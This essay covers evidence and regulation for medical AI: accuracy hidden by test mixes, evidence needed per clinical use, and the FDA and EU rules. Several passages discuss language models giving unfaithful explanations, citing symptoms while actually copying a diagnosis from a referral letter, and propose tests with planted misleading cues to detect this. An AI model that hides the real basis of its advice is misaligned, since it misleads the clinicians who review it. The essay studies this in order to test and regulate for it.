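Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It ranked people with asthma as lower risk than other patients. This was accurate, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. But if a hospital had used the ranking to decide whom to send home, some patients with asthma could have died.

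Knowing why the program ranked asthmatic patients with pneumonia as low risk gives a warning that testing couldn't safely provide. Defenders of reliability can reply that the hospital should test the program for the decision it will support, and in principle they are right. But no ethics committee would approve an experiment that sent these patients home to measure how many died.

In *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Toma and Yusupov (2026) argue that medical AI is reliable on common cases and fails on rare ones. They cite programs that seemed to detect COVID-19 on X-rays but relied on incidental features of the images and failed at new hospitals. Many of their examples are image classifiers, which provide indirect evidence about language models.

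They also argue that statistics about a population can't provide certainty about one patient. If a program detects 95% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of people without pneumonia, a doctor still can't be sure that a particular positive result is right. But if 10% of the patients tested have pneumonia, a patient with a positive result has a 51% chance of having it. Doctors routinely act on probabilities like this, including those from blood tests whose mechanism they understand well.

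In *Can Large Language Models Function as Scientific Reasoning Engines?*, Cerrato and Halamka contrast language models, which string together probable words, with decision support built on explicit rules that clinicians have tested. Part of their evidence is ChatGPT's description of how language models work, which deserves as much caution as any other explanation a model writes. They also describe a newborn whose doctor, Isaac Kohane, gave GPT-4 the symptoms, hormone levels and ultrasound findings. GPT-4 suggested congenital adrenal hyperplasia, a hormone disorder, and genetic testing confirmed it. Kohane didn't need to know how GPT-4 had reached the diagnosis because he could check it independently.

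Where no such test exists, the doctor has to weigh the advice itself. Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that if AI becomes more accurate than practitioners, practitioners will have a professional obligation to follow it, at least when they have no reason not to. They worry that AI's opacity makes following it hard to reconcile with patient-centred decision making.

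A doctor can contest advice by arguing that the conclusion is wrong, which requires only the patient's details and good medical evidence. The doctor can also ask whether the adviser overlooked something, such as a pregnancy, or gave too much weight to an old note. Answering that requires a faithful account of what the advice was based on.

Advice that doctors can contest may also help patients more than more accurate advice that they can't. Suppose a doctor is right in 70% of cases and a model is right in 90%, with independent errors. If the doctor accepts half of the model's good corrections and 30% of its bad ones, together they get 81% of cases right. Suppose another model is right in only 85% of cases but gives reasons the doctor can check. If the doctor accepts 90% of its good corrections and 20% of its bad ones, they get 91% right. Whether explanations have this effect needs testing.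 According to *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, they can raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged.

### A test score that hides the errors

Suppose a model is right on 90% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones. If u is the share of unfamiliar cases, then

accuracy = 0.9 × (1 − u) + 0.6 × u

| | Unfamiliar cases | Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 familiar and unfamiliar cases combined | Errors on unfamiliar cases |
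|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 2% | 89.4% | 106 | 8 |
| Clinic | 20% | 84.0% | 160 | 80 |

The overall score falls by only 5.4 points, but the errors on unfamiliar cases rise from 8 to 80 per 1,000. In the clinic, patients with unfamiliar cases are a fifth of the total and suffer half of the errors. A doctor who knew only the test score would have no reason to be more careful with them.

The test can also give a higher score to the model that does worse in the clinic. Suppose a second model is right on 88% of familiar cases and 85% of unfamiliar ones. It scores 87.9% on the test, 1.5 points below the first model, but 87.4% in the clinic, 3.4 points above it. The second model is the better choice whenever more than about 7% of patients are unfamiliar cases.

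Reporting the two groups separately would reveal the problem, but the test would need more unfamiliar cases. In an exam the size of MedQA's test set, 2% is about 25 questions. If a model scores 60% on 25 questions, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

Hospitals also can't easily tell which cases are unfamiliar to a model, because its training data is usually secret and the cases physicians find hard aren't a reliable guide. Understanding how a model produces its answers would help researchers decide where to look for weak spots, but they can't yet trace most answers reliably. For now, hospitals have to find them mostly by testing, with altered cases and with patients from the groups they treat.

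The reliability view is right that strong evidence of accuracy can justify trusting a model without an explanation of how it reaches its answers, as long as the evidence covers the kinds of cases the model will be used on. How the model reaches its answers matters most when testers can't collect those cases or don't know which ones to collect.

### What evidence each use needs

Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that the evidence needed for a medical AI system should depend on its intended use, and that good results on past data don't establish that it will be useful for diagnosis. The uses below are listed roughly from least to most risky. Performance means correct answers on new cases, sensitivity means answers that change when the relevant facts do, and process means steps that actually produce the answer.

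| Use | Suitable evidence | Kind of reasoning it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting notes | Comparison with recordings of visits | Mostly performance |
| Finding evidence | Checks for false, misread and missing sources | Mostly performance |
| Second opinion | Trials of clinicians with and without it | Performance and sensitivity; process if clinicians rely on its reasons |
| Triage | Silent testing on consecutive patients, then a trial | Performance and sensitivity |
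| Acting without review | Randomised trials of patient outcomes, then monitoring | Performance and sensitivity |

A clinician who was in the room can correct a model's draft of the visit note, so nobody needs to know how the model wrote it. But the draft must differ depending on whether the patient reports or denies chest pain. Testers should count invented and missing findings, and how many of these errors clinicians notice before signing. An error they miss could mislead any doctor who later reads the record and distort the output of any model that uses it.

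When a model is used to find evidence, a doctor can open each trial it cites and check the results, so how the model found the trial doesn't matter. It is harder to notice a relevant trial that the model missed. A fair test would have librarians or specialists search for evidence on the same questions, then compare what they missed with what the model missed.

The value of a second opinion depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose the doctor and the model are each right in 80% of cases, with independent errors, and when both are wrong they name the same wrong diagnosis half the time. They agree on the right answer in 64% of cases and on a wrong one in 2%, so when they agree, they are right about 97% of the time. But if the model only repeats the diagnosis in the referral letter, its agreement leaves the chance that the diagnosis is right at 80%. Exam scores don't show whether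 a model does this. Testers should add wrong diagnoses to some referral letters and see how often the model adopts them. They should also measure what clinicians do with the advice, since the trials with GPT-4 showed that a model's large advantage can nearly disappear when people use it.

**Triage.** The main question is how many urgent patients the software puts at the back of the queue. If its true miss rate is 1%, the chance that it misses none of 300 urgent patients is

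0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

To rule out a miss rate of 1% or more with reasonable confidence, the hospital would need to test the software on about 300 urgent patients and find no misses. If 5% of arrivals are urgent, that takes about 6,000 arrivals. The hospital could run the software on them while nurses decide as usual, without seeing its ratings. It should also count the patients the software rates too urgent, because they delay everyone else. Staff have little time to read explanations during triage, so even explanations that accurately describe the software's reasoning would give little protection.

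When software acts without review, no doctor can catch a bad argument, so the evidence has to show that patients do at least as well as with ordinary care, and someone has to check again after each update. Developers can reduce this burden by limiting what the model decides. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc, which US regulators cleared in December 2025, as a conversational layer around a fixed medical protocol, with clinicians supervising. The protocol's safety then doesn't depend on whether the language model can reason, though the model still has to interpret what the patient says correctly.

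Faithful reasoning matters most for second opinions, where a clinician has time to read the model's reasons and may base a decision on them. In the riskiest uses, nobody reads the reasons in time, so the need for faithful reasoning doesn't simply rise with risk. In those uses, knowing how the model reaches its answers would help mainly before deployment, by showing where to test it.

### What US rules require

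In the US, whether regulators examine decision support software before it goes on sale can depend on how well clinicians can review its advice. A law from 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some of this software from the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains the exclusion in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The version now in force dates from 29 January 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but the four conditions come from the law. To qualify, the software must

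1. not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing;
2. display or analyse medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline;
3. support or give recommendations to a health professional, rather than to a patient;
4. be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

A language model that reads a doctor's notes and suggests a differential diagnosis could meet the first three conditions. The FDA's examples include software that does this from symptoms, vital signs and lab values. The FDA also doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when such software names a single diagnosis because the alternatives are highly improbable, provided the software meets the other conditions.

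For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, list the information the software uses, and describe in plain language how they built and validated it. The output should also point out missing or unexpected data about the patient. In one FDA example, software uses an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. It counts as a device because the doctor can't see which inputs it considered, which variables most influenced the recommendation, or enough about the data to judge whether the results apply to other patients. In another example, software that ranks treatments for depression fails the condition because it doesn't provide the full studies or identify those that best match the patient.

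Software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. According to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, the agency left unclear which decisions count as time-critical.

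Judged by reliability, this arrangement looks backwards, because software with a reviewable basis can be sold without showing the FDA that it is accurate, while software without one needs evidence of safety and effectiveness. The exclusion is sensible for a program that matches a patient to a published guideline, since a doctor can check each step. It is riskier for a language model, because GPT-4 sometimes argued for a wrong diagnosis without any false logic that a doctor could notice.

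### An explanation that hides the basis

The "basis" of a recommendation could mean the evidence that supports it or the inputs and steps that produced it. These are the same for software that applies a guideline, but they can differ for a language model.

If a model takes its diagnosis from a referral letter but its explanation cites only the patient's symptoms, a doctor can still review that explanation and may find a flaw in it. But the doctor has not reviewed the actual basis for the diagnosis, which was the letter.

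The FDA's mammogram example suggests that the second meaning matters, because one of the software's faults is that it doesn't reveal the key variables behind its recommendation. If so, an unfaithful explanation fails the condition even if every sentence in it is medically correct. But the FDA's recommendations for meeting the condition don't include a test of faithfulness. A developer could describe the training data, list the patient's entire record as input and provide a fluent rationale, and the doctor still wouldn't know which part of the record affected the recommendation.

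A stricter approach would require developers to plant misleading suggestions in test cases and report how often the software follows them without disclosing their influence. The software could also link each claim to a line in the record or a guideline, and show whether its advice changes when the earlier diagnosis is removed. The links would let people review the evidence even if nobody could verify the model's internal steps.

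### Proposals for generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a different approach to regulating devices that use generative AI. It says its paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither guidance nor a change of policy. The proposal resembles how doctors are licensed. Developers would first test a device on skills such as gathering information, recognising emergencies and expressing uncertainty, and then confirm its performance in more realistic settings. This second stage could range from tests on past patient data or conversations with actors to a prospective study.

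Risk would depend on how far the software directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, reports examples from the paper. Advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high risk, even though both only provide information. Telling the user to talk to a doctor wouldn't lower the risk rating.

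This is close to the reliability view. Of the ten areas of testing that Innolitics lists, none covers whether explanations are faithful, though one covers whether answers stay the same when information is reworded or reordered. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices* quotes the paper as proposing to evaluate "the final user-facing device" rather than the underlying model alone. A developer therefore couldn't rely on the model's size or exam score.

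The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports this, partly because a study before sale covers only one version of a model. Monitoring would also cover the kinds of patients missing from a test set. But some of those patients would be harmed before anyone found the model's faults, so this approach is easier to defend for drafting notes than for triage.

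Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers have asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. That argument is in tension with an exclusion that depends on each clinician's ability to review the advice.

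### What European rules require

The European Union has no equivalent exclusion for software whose basis a doctor can review. Under the Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least a class IIa device, the second-lowest of four main classes. Its class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent body must assess devices in class IIa or above before sale. This assessment doesn't guarantee a benefit over ordinary care, since physicians using Prof. Valmed, a certified device, were no more accurate than those using their usual resources.

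The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those for triaging emergency patients. Developers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records and provide for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret and overrule its output and stay alert to automation bias.

Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the main duties for systems on that list now apply from 2 December 2027, and that other high-risk deadlines move to August 2028. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much, argues that the changes mostly buy time (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026). The reform also removes some double regulation, according to *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?* (Wery, 2026), so developers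 of medical software need to check which duties still come from the AI Act and which from device law.

An unfaithful explanation is a problem under the European rules too, because a doctor who doesn't know that a model copied a diagnosis from a referral letter can't interpret the model's agreement correctly. Such an explanation might exempt the software from assessment in the US, but it wouldn't in Europe.
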